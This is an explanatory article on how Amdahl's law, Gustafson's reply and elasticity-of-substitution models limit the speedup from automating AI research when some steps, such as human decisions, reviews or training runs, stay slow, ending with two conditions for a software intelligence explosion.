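# Amdahl's law and human bottlenecks in models of automated AI research

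## What is Amdahl's law, and what counts as a human step in AI research?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering that gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Its best-known consequence is that the part that stays slow limits the total speedup, however fast the rest becomes. The law began as an argument about computers with many processors, and researchers have since applied it to AI research. AI companies now give much of the work of building AI systems to AI systems, but people still do some of it, either because AI does it badly or because someone has decided that a person must do it. If those people are the slow part, the formula gives the maximum speedup of the whole process.

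Some large claims about the future of AI depend on that figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and it lists tasks that are hard to automate among the frictions that could slow it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already met the problem on a small scale. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* mentions Amdahl's law by name and reports that the company's engineers now produce so much code with Claude's help that human review has become a bottleneck.

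### From parallel computers to a formula

Gene Amdahl made the original argument in a short conference paper while working at IBM. For a decade, others in the field had been saying that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress would come from connecting many computers to work on one problem together. Amdahl (1967) disagreed. His main evidence was that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be inherently sequential, so it could not be divided among extra processors. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the 40%, but that cutting it to a third of its original level was highly improbable. That would leave between 13% and 20% of the work sequential, and he concluded that throughput could rise to at most five to seven times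 the sequential rate.

The paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint point out, and the formula that carries Amdahl's name came later. It takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a process takes time T from start to finish. A fraction h of that time, the serial share, goes on steps that do not get faster and that everything else has to wait for. The remaining fraction, 1 − h, gets faster by a factor a. The slow steps still take hT. The rest used to take (1 − h)T and now takes (1 − h)T/a. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time, and T cancels:

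S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

As a grows without bound, (1 − h)/a shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h. This matches Amdahl's own figures, since a sequential share of 20% gives a limit of 5 and a share of 13.3% gives a limit of 7.5.

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and 10 of those go on steps that people carry out while everything else waits, so h is 10%. If AI makes the other 90 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 days and the whole cycle takes 14.5, a speedup of 100/14.5, or about 6.9. The human steps still take 10 days, but they now fill 69% of the cycle. If AI makes the other work 200 times faster instead of 20, the speedup rises only to 9.6. Even with infinitely fast machines, the cycle would take 10 days, a speedup of 10.

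The same 20-fold improvement speeds up the whole process far less when it applies to a smaller part of it. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on chip design, AI speeds up only the writing of a design, which takes a fifth of the total time. The whole process then gets 1.235 times faster, and no further improvement in writing can make it more than 1.25 times faster. Wang offers these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement of real chip projects.

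| Serial share h | Speedup if the rest is 20 times faster | Speedup if the rest is 100 times faster | Limit (1/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 91.0 | 1,000 |

The top row is the standard textbook case. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), a column on parallel programming, explains that if half of a program runs sequentially, the maximum speedup is two, whatever resources go into the other half. In the bottom row, where the serial share is 0.1%, machines that work 20 times faster deliver almost the full 20, and the ceiling of 1,000 has little effect. A slow step begins to dominate only once a reaches roughly 1/h, when it takes up about half of the remaining cycle time. A serial share of 1% therefore matters little to a forecast that research will go five times faster, but it is a serious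 obstacle to one such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, with its speedups of hundreds or thousands.

### Where people act in a research cycle

To apply the formula to AI research, one has to know what the steps are. At a leading AI company, the cycle is roughly to choose a question, write the code, run experiments, read the results, decide to train a new model, train it, evaluate it, and approve it for use.

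People still make most of the choices about what to work on. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that its judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers some 400,000 coding sessions and finds the same division of labour on a smaller scale. In a typical session, the person makes most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the performance gap used to measure progress, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale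 models, and people had still picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. This division of labour is also changing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Coding is the most automated step. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Running a small experiment may only require launching that code. A large experiment has to be spread over many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in, often relying on rules of thumb. AI systems may be able to help with this, but there is little data on how well they do it.

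When the results come back, AI systems already draw the charts and find patterns across runs, while people, at Anthropic at least, decide which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Some of the delay at this stage would remain even if people read the results faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two real-world bottlenecks that benchmarks of research skill leave out: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

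The decision to train a new model differs from the other steps because it commits a great deal of computing power at once. In their paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues class setting research priorities, training runs and deployment as high-stakes decisions, and they want companies to survey staff on AI's part in each. Training itself is mostly waiting, and runs can currently take three months or more.

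After a model is trained, software runs tests on it, and models grade some of the results. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeeded. People still have to write harder tests when a new model becomes too capable for the old ones to measure well. This happened when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

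Approval comes last in this list, though smaller approvals occur throughout the cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies keep permission lists, which set out the actions an AI system may take alone and those that need a person's review or consent. At the highest level of automation, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved. According to Mint's September 2026 news report *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says it has not reached that level in any of the research work it measured.

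### Three reasons why a step stays slow

Some of these steps fall to people because AI cannot yet do them well enough. Choosing problems is the usual example. Better models shrink such steps and may eventually eliminate them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this idea by treating a task as a series of decisions. In some fraction of them, the AI agent cannot infer what the person wants, so the person has to supply it. That fraction takes the place of h. Liang acknowledges that the main result, that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, follows almost directly from assuming that the fraction stays constant.

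A rule may also require a person to perform a step. For example, a company or government might require a named person to sign before the training of a successor model begins, however capable the models become. That step remains until someone changes the rule, and how much it slows research depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes at the time.

Some steps are also slow for physical reasons and involve almost no human work. The blogger evnm gives a cooking example in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*. A recipe takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the 15 minutes to one, but the total time falls by only 23% because the roasting takes as long as before. A training run is like the roasting. It is not a human step, but it belongs in h for as long as nothing shortens it. More or faster chips can shorten it, and so can methods that reach the same capability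 with less training. Developers can also partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting afresh. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues distinguish time-intensive processes from hard-to-automate tasks, and they say that direct evidence on how much the long processes would slow progress is lacking.

A day spent waiting for a signature and a day spent waiting for a chip add the same amount to h, because the formula ignores the reason for a delay. The reason matters a great deal, however, to anyone who wants to raise the limit on the speedup. If a 100-day cycle contains 30 days of training that nothing shortens and 5 days of human decisions, the serial share is 35% and the limit is 2.9. Removing the human decisions entirely raises the limit only to 3.3.

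Some steps are hard to classify. Liang groups regulatory approval with laboratory work and clinical trials as delays that no amount of intelligence can shorten, but a legislature could vote to shorten an approval process, and it could not shorten the time a drug takes to act. Code review is harder still. An automated reviewer at Anthropic now reads every proposed code change, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on the company's website. If a later version caught everything a human reviewer would and the company still insisted on a human reviewer, human review would change from a step that AI could not do to one that the company required, even though the same person would be reading the same code.

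### Staff hours and the critical path

The formula uses elapsed time, so h depends only on human steps on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines how long the whole process takes. Other work can take many hours without delaying the process. If researchers spend 10% of their hours on decisions that AI cannot make, h may not be 10%.

Suppose a team of ten completes a cycle in 40 working days of eight hours each, or 3,200 hours of labour. A director has to approve the training run before it can start. The file sits on her desk for three days, and then she takes an hour to read it. Measured in staff hours, the approval is 0.03% of the work, which would put the ceiling on the speedup above 3,000 times. On the critical path, it takes a little over 3 of the 40 days, about 8%, so the ceiling is roughly 13 times.

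The opposite error is to count human hours that do not delay the work. The journalist Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes how Anthropic monitors the roughly 30,000 AI agents at work on its main internal platform. One system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and around 50 of the most pressing go to people. This review happens after the agents have acted, so the agents do not wait for it, and the reviewers' hours add nothing to h unless a reviewer finds something that halts the work. Liang's model also distinguishes human effort from elapsed time. Total human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, but elapsed time can grow as slowly as the square root of the task's size, because a team can divide the judging among its members.

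Published figures on automation therefore need careful interpretation. Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development means that, for this share of the work, Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure doesn't show how long the supervision takes or whether other work has to wait for it. Time-tracking software, which Chan and colleagues recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, would usefully show researchers shifting from coding to checking, but it would still only count hours. Wang asks for the data that the formula needs: a timestamp for each task and a record of which tasks depend on others. Without these data, one cannot tell whether faster work saved any time or just spent longer waiting for a mandatory review.

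The critical path can also shift as the work speeds up, so a step that adds no time now can become the bottleneck later. Suppose 100 days of machine work run alongside a ten-day human review. Nobody waits for the review, so h is zero and the formula sets no limit. If the machines become 20 times faster, they finish in 5 days, but the cycle takes 10 because the review is now the longer branch. The speedup cannot exceed 10, however fast the machines get. Amdahl anticipated this, writing that his limit of five to seven held even if a separate processor took over the housekeeping.

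### When one input can stand in for another

The formula also assumes that more of the fast work can never make up for a shortage of the slow work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the example of left and right shoes, which have a σ close to 0 because an extra left shoe is no use without a right one. Butter and margarine have a high σ because margarine can replace butter in most uses. Inputs with a σ below 1 are called complements, and those with a σ above 1 are called substitutes. Kwa applies the idea to a researcher who divides the day between coding and everything else, with AI speeding up only the coding. If coding originally took half the day and σ is 0, the researcher's output can at most double, and Kwa's equation for the gain becomes Amdahl's formula, with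 the non-coding half as h. With a higher σ, the same faster coding produces a larger gain because the researcher can replace some thinking with more code, for instance by testing ten rough ideas instead of one carefully chosen idea. Kwa does not claim to know the value of σ for AI research, and tries a range.

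## Is the limit as hard as the formula says?

Amdahl's formula assumes that the work stays the same and only the time it takes changes. The same people carry out the same steps in experiments of the same size. But a research group with much faster machines would move people around, run checks it used to skip, attempt larger experiments and choose them more carefully. Wang makes a similar point about the chip-design example, using the equation to warn against careless extrapolation from one fast step while cautioning that it is no argument against large gains from AI in general.

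### Moving people to the remaining steps

If people spend 10 days of a 100-day cycle choosing what to test, and AI builds and runs the tests almost instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10 times. A researcher who works alone reaches that limit only by spending the 90 freed days choosing more tests.

In a team, reassigning people can raise the limit. Suppose a team of ten has the same 100-day cycle, but only one member chooses the tests while the other nine wait. Once AI does the building and running, a cycle takes 10 days and the speedup is again 10. If all ten share the choosing equally, the cycle shrinks to one day and the limit rises to 100. The formula treats the human step as a fixed length of time, but here it is a fixed amount of labour.

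Few decisions divide that neatly, and people who work together spend time coordinating. Liang models this with two overheads that rise with the size of the team. The first is the time spent keeping everyone's intentions consistent, and the second is the time spent fitting their results together, which also grows with the output of their AI agents. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that cut the human work on each decision to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units, a speedup of only 1.8. Liang chose the values for these overheads as illustrations rather than measuring them. If AI took over fitting the results together and eliminated that overhead, the same equation would give 32 units of time and a speedup of 3.2.

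### Doing more of what has become cheap

Suppose a researcher spends 10 days of a 100-day project reading earlier work, and AI makes the reading 100 times faster. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.9 + 0.001), or 1.11. But the researcher stopped after 10 days because an eleventh day of reading would have helped the project less than a day spent on something else. When a day's reading takes five minutes, it is worth reading far more, perhaps enough to discover that somebody has already tried the idea and failed. The project is then better, though it may end only a little sooner or no sooner at all.

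In this respect Amdahl's figure is a minimum. The researcher can always do the same amount of reading as before and finish 1.11 times faster, so a sensible researcher will do something else only if it is worth more. The more that extra reading can make up for a shortage of thinking or experiments, the larger the gain. If it cannot make up for them at all, the gain stays at 1.11.

### Attempting larger problems

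The best-known reply to Amdahl came from Sandia National Laboratories. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported that a machine with 1,024 processors had run three engineering simulations 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than a single processor would have. Serial work took up 0.4% to 0.8% of the run, and for shares of that size Amdahl's formula appears to allow a speedup of 110 to 200.

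Gustafson explained that, outside academic research, hardly anyone runs the same problem on ever larger machines. Users who get more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and let the problem grow. Loading the program and other serial work took no longer for a large problem than for a small one, while the parallel work grew in proportion to the number of processors.

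If h′ is the serial share of the time on the fast machine, and a is the factor by which that machine speeds up the rest, a slow machine would need h′ + (1 − h′)a times as long to do the same job. Gustafson, who credits his colleague E. Barsis with the formula, calls this the scaled speedup:

scaled S = h′ + (1 − h′)a

This speedup grows linearly with a and has no ceiling. For the 100-day research cycle with 10 days of human steps, Amdahl's formula gave a speedup of 6.9 when AI made everything else 20 times faster. If the group instead keeps to its 100-day schedule and fills the other 90 days with 20 times as much machine work, it does in 100 days what would once have taken 1,810 days, a speedup of 18.1.

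Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two formulas are the same law, with the serial share measured against different totals. Gustafson measured it against the running time on 1,024 processors, while Amdahl's formula requires the running time on a single processor. Measured that way, the same serial work is 0.0004% to 0.0008% of the total, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016 to 1,020. In the research example, the 10 human days are 10% of the new cycle but only 0.55% of the 1,810 days of work. Gustafson found that the serial share shrinks when the problem grows and the serial work does not, which is consistent with Amdahl's limit.

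As HPCwire points out, the argument works only if the serial part does not grow with the problem, or grows slowly enough to ignore. Some human steps may meet this condition, such as signing a form, which takes as long for a large training run as for a small one. But making sense of twenty times as many results probably takes longer. If human time grows in proportion to the size of the project, the ceiling is 10 again. If it grows with the square root of the size, a project 100 times as large needs 100 days of human time, so its ceiling is 100.

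The scaled speedup also measures the amount of work done, not how valuable it is. Researchers do not necessarily learn 20 times as much from an experiment that uses 20 times as much computation.

### Getting more from each cycle

The pace of research is the number of cycles per year multiplied by the progress made in each. Amdahl's limit applies only to the number of cycles. If human steps limit a group to ten times as many cycles as before, and AI makes each cycle three times as productive, the group advances 30 times as fast.

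Choosing better experiments is one way to make a cycle more productive, and *AI 2027* relies on it in its reply to the Amdahl objection. Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, answered that AI research involves many activities and that better choices cannot make up for every bottleneck. Newman later withdrew part of this criticism in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but still wanted evidence of how much superhuman judgement could increase what researchers get out of each experiment.

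Extra work within a cycle does not always replace extra cycles. Suppose a team wants the highest value of a training setting at which a model still trains properly, and has 1,048,576 values to choose from. With one test per cycle, it can halve the range each time and find the answer in 20 cycles. With 1,023 evenly spaced tests per cycle, it can cut the range to a 1,024th each time and finish in two. Running about a thousand times as many tests per cycle therefore cuts the number of cycles only tenfold. If the team instead had a million unrelated ideas and wanted to keep the best, no test would depend on the result of another, so running 1,023 tests per cycle would get through the list 1,023 times as fast as running one.

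### The general formula

How much it is worth to do more of the cheap work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to a model in which people and AI systems share out the tasks of AI research. The tasks run from 0 to 1, and r(i) is the amount of work that goes into task i. Together they produce a total research input R:

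R = [∫ r(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The tasks are complements, so σ lies between 0 and 1 and the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. A neglected task, with a small r(i), adds a large term to the integral and pulls R down, while a task with a very large r(i) adds almost nothing to the integral.

The most research that L people can support follows in a few steps. Before automation, they spread themselves evenly, every task gets L, and R equals L. AI then learns to do a share α of the tasks, the automated share, and AI labour becomes unlimited. On those tasks r(i) is infinite, so their terms in the integral fall to zero. All L people move to the remaining share, 1 − α, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − α). The integral is now (1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ − 1)/σ). Raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

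R = (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) × L/(1 − α) = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) is 1 and the limit is L/(1 − α). This is Amdahl's 1/h, with the share of tasks left to people in place of the share of time. When σ is above 0, both the exponent and the limit are larger.

The second factor in the middle expression, L/(1 − α), comes from moving people to the tasks that AI cannot do. The first comes from the abundant output of the other tasks. If people could not change tasks, only the first factor would multiply L. The table shows the results with and without moving people for an automated share of 90%, as multiples of the research input before automation.

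| σ | Limit if people stay on their old tasks | Limit if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 366 |

Moving people raises the limit by a factor of ten in every row. Substitution has no effect at σ = 0 but raises the limit by a factor of 37 at σ = 0.61, so the limit depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI and the economy by the research institute Epoch AI, and says that no estimate exists for AI research. His range for σ runs from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the limit would be so high, about 760,000, that it would hardly matter.

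The higher limits also take far more AI labour to approach. With a finite amount of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers, and with people working only on the tasks that AI cannot do, Tadepalli's formula becomes

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 and α = 90%, AI labour worth nine times the human staff is enough to reach the limit of 10. At σ = 0.5, AI labour worth 100 times the staff gives 55 out of a possible 100. At σ = 0.61, the same amount gives 68 out of a possible 366.

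We can apply the same way of combining tasks to the literature review, where AI made a tenth of the researcher's work 100 times faster. The overall gain is [0.9 + 0.1 × 100^(−(1 − σ))]^(−1/(1 − σ)), which is 1.11 at σ = 0 and 1.21 at σ = 0.5. Even instant reading would raise the second figure only to 1.23. Substitution makes very little difference when AI does only a few of the tasks, though it makes a great difference when AI does most of them.

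All these limits apply to research input (R), and the rate of progress rises by less. Tadepalli makes that rate proportional to R^λ, where λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research input would make progress only ten times faster, and a 366-fold increase would make it 19 times faster. Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and Tadepalli compares that difficulty with the growth of α and X to find when progress would keep accelerating.

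### Steps that take a fixed time

Tadepalli's limit depends on people being able to move freely to the remaining tasks and get more done there. Many human steps are labour-limited, so they get shorter when more people share them, but others are time-limited, and extra people do not shorten them.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to lower a robot factory's production costs. No number of today's engineers with today's tools will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI experiments also involve steps that must happen in order, because parts of a training run can't start until earlier parts finish. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips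 shorten each run.

Researchers also can't avoid working in sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and just storing them with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

A human decision can be time-limited too. Suppose a company's rules give its board five days to consider each new model before the next cycle begins, and doubling the size of the board would not shorten this. If a cycle originally took 100 days, the maximum speedup is 20-fold, or 73 cycles a year. This limit doesn't depend on σ, because σ describes how well one kind of work replaces another, and the rule requires five days to pass however the work is done.

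The five days do not cap the progress made in each cycle. If the company makes every cycle twice as productive, its research could go up to 40 times as fast as before. How much more productive a cycle can become depends on the problem. In the search for a training setting, running a thousand times as many tests per cycle cut the number of cycles only tenfold.

Most approvals contain each kind of delay. Hiring more directors could shorten the three days a file waits on a busy director's desk, but would do little to shorten the hour of reading unless the directors divided the file and someone combined their opinions.

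Overlapping the cycles is another way to get past the limit. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's lists pipelining as a way to reduce the serial part of a computation. In a pipeline, one job enters the first stage while an earlier job is still in the second. An AI company could likewise train one model while its board considers another. Each model would still wait five days, but more than 73 could pass through in a year. This works only if the models are independent. The second model has to wait if the first is supposed to help design it, or if the company needs the board's verdict on the first to decide how to train the second.

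Trammell also thinks time-limited steps may get shorter. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel, and better robots might rebuild the production line much faster. He uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. In his view, a lack of researchers has usually mattered more than a lack of this technology, but that could change if AI multiplies the number of researchers faster than the technology improves. Few people have studied how fast it improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and time limit, to see when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way.

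### Does human work grow with the task?

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang's paper, makes the case for a hard limit. Of the E decisions in a task, a fraction ν are novel, and the person has to specify those because the agent cannot infer them. The person also checks the agent's output, corrects its errors and divides the work into suitable pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these costs a fixed amount per decision. Human effort H is therefore

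H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verification, correction and decomposition. A better agent reduces the terms in the bracket. But unless all of them reach zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. If that is right, Gustafson's reply fails for AI research, because the human part grows as fast as the problem.

Liang illustrates the model with a simulation in which every decision has a fixed chance of being novel. Specifying a novel decision takes the person 1 unit of effort, checking any decision takes 0.05, and correcting an error takes 2. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. A fourth setting has a better agent, which gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, catches 80% of its own errors and needs less checking. Liang ran each setting 50 times at nine task sizes, from 10 decisions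 to 5,000, and fitted the exponent that relates human effort to task size. An exponent of 1 means that effort grows in proportion to task size.

| Setting | Fitted exponent | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of decisions novel | 0.999 | 0.377 |
| 30% novel | 1.004 | 0.841 |
| 80% novel | 1.002 | 1.990 |
| 30% novel, better agent | 1.004 | 0.360 |

The exponents could hardly have come out differently, because the expected effort per decision is the same whether the task has ten decisions or a million. With 10% novelty, that effort is 0.1 for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.23 for correcting errors, a total of 0.38. Liang accepts that the simulations do not prove the model.

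Effort per decision is a more useful measure. In Liang's model of teams, a person without AI spends 1 unit of effort per decision, so an effort of 0.377 is a speedup of about 2.7. If 10% of decisions are novel, the formula would give a limit of 10, but checking and correcting together take nearly three times as much effort as the novel decisions. A forecaster who counts only the decisions that AI cannot make will therefore set the limit too high. At 80% novelty, using the agent doubles the person's work.

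One of the assumptions Liang lists is that decisions are independent. In practice, a single choice near the start of a project can settle hundreds of later ones. Liang replies that this reduces human effort by a large factor but leaves it growing almost as fast as the task. That is true if a person has to decide something at every level of detail, but if they decide only the few questions at the top, the number of human decisions can stay the same however many lower-level decisions there are. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and neither would have taken longer if the agents had run ten times as many experiments.

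The theory also assumes that the agent does not learn during the task. If the novel share fell in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the decisions made so far, the person would have to make only about nine of 5,000 decisions, instead of 500 at a constant 10%. Liang considers this the most likely way for the theory to fail, though he wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way. Learning would not be enough by itself, because checking 5,000 decisions at 0.05 units each would still take 250 units.

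Automatic tests can reduce the human effort required. For entirely novel work, Liang estimates that it falls from 1.07 units per decision when only a person can judge the result to 0.22 when a machine can check it fully. The effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, partly because the formula behind these figures includes an irreducible 0.02 per decision for coordination.

The model also leaves out substitution, which amounts to setting σ at 0. It assumes that every novel decision needs a person and that no amount of routine work can replace that person. This seems reasonable for decisions about what a company wants its AI model to do. But when the question is which of ten methods will work best, the agent can often try all ten instead of relying on a person's judgment.

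Even if every assumption holds, proportional growth in human effort does not determine how high the limit is. If the person's effort falls from 1 unit per decision to 0.01, the work goes 100 times as fast, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang grants that a fall from 1 to 0.1 would be an enormous gain, and that ν shrinks over the years as novel work becomes routine. So the limit is hard for a given set of agents and tasks, but it rises as the agents improve. The evidence Liang cites includes a trial with 16 software developers and a survey of about 39,000 professionals, but it cannot settle how human effort scales because, as he describes the studies, none measured how that effort changes with the size of a task.

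Liang applies the argument to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the last, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 10. Liang says this yields exactly Amodei's timetable, but the century would shrink to ten years only if the routine work took no time. If routine work became ten times faster, which Liang calls plausible, the overall speedup would be 5.3 and the century would take 19 years. Finishing in five years would require the chain of insights to make up no more than 5% of the work.

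The chain of insights, too, is a human bottleneck only while people do the thinking. Liang concedes that if an AI system thought 100 times as fast as a human researcher, it could get through a year's worth of successive insights in a few days.

Liang excludes work from the theory when people can state the goal completely at the start and a machine can measure success, because human effort then need not grow with the task. His example is the automatic search for good training settings. Making a model reach a given test score with less computation is a similar problem, as is a large part of AI research. Deciding whether a finished model is fit for release is harder to hand over to a machine, because people often do not know what they will object to until they see it.

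## Can AI progress keep accelerating while some tasks stay human?

Amdahl's law gives the limit on speedup for a fixed set of human tasks. AI research is unusual because it produces better AI, which can take over more of those tasks, raising the limit for later research. Whether progress can keep accelerating depends on how fast the human share shrinks and whether there is enough AI labour to approach the higher limit.

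### Weak links in economic growth

Economists asked a similar question about whole economies before they asked it about AI research. They call a task a weak link if it holds down total output and more of the other tasks cannot make up for it, which is the case when σ is low. As machines make the other tasks cheap, the weak links take up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied automation and growth in a 2017 model with many tasks. Tadepalli, who applies that model to AI research, says the Baumol effect is why the three economists emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

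Suppose machine labour is unlimited, σ is 0.5, and machines halve the share of tasks left to people every ten years. The limit on output is proportional to 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where 1 − α is the human share. The limit therefore quadruples every ten years, which is a constant growth rate of about 15% a year. For growth to accelerate, each halving has to take less time than the one before. If the human share stops shrinking, automation stops raising the limit.

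Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's 2026 working paper on automation is subtitled *How weak links tame the growth explosion*. Tadepalli says his model's mechanics are almost identical to those of their model and the 2017 model.

### How large one increase in speed can be

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the 2017 model, applies weak links to a single laboratory. The laboratory has a fixed budget for people and machines and spends it where it does the most good. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with the parameter θ = (σ − 1)/σ. In his main example, θ is −1, so σ is 0.5, and a third of the budget goes to machines.

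Even if the machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do, research in this laboratory speeds up by a factor of only (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Some of those machines are microscopes and particle accelerators, which better software cannot replace. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, the limit is a factor of (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

Jones treats Amdahl's law as the case where θ is −1, because the law takes a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. This is right if the laboratory cannot move money between tasks, and the first limit would then be 1.5. If the laboratory can move the money that the machines no longer need to the human tasks, the limit rises by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25.

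The limit rises much more when AI takes over tasks that people now do. The table assumes that AI is infinitely good at every automated task, including the ones it takes over from people.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Limit on the speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

For research to go ten times faster, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. Beyond that point, the productivity required of machines falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they have to become only about ten times as productive.

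These figures depend on θ. Jones takes his value from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. However, that study compared research done by different people, not by people with different machines. Jones also points out, more informally, that his computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced correspondingly faster. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but not of how far below. If such calculations were 5% of an economist's work, making them instant would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.11 at σ = 0.5 and 1.35 at σ = 0.83, and an observer might not notice either speedup.

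Jones expects the effect to vary between fields. It could be enormous where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest where much of it is experiment, as in drug development. He takes the abilities of AI as given and calculates the immediate increase in speed. Later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. Research that improves AI might offset this, but his model doesn't include that feedback.

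### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model adds the feedback. It asks when there would be a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. The level of AI technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1 − β)

where R is the research input from people and AI together, δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β is how quickly research gets harder. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

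g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

For g to keep rising, R^λ has to grow faster than A^β, which means better AI has to add to research faster than research gets harder.

Better AI adds to research in two ways. It raises efficiency, the AI labour that each unit of computing power supplies. With hardware fixed, AI labour X is proportional to A^η. Better AI also raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. The share left to people, 1 − α, equals A^(−μ), so it shrinks as A rises but never reaches zero.

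Two limits apply to R. It cannot exceed all the labour there is, L + X, and when AI is very advanced this grows like A^η. It also cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), the limit that the human tasks impose, which grows like A^(μ/(1 − σ)). In the long run R grows at the slower of these two rates. Putting each rate into the equation for g gives the two conditions:

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

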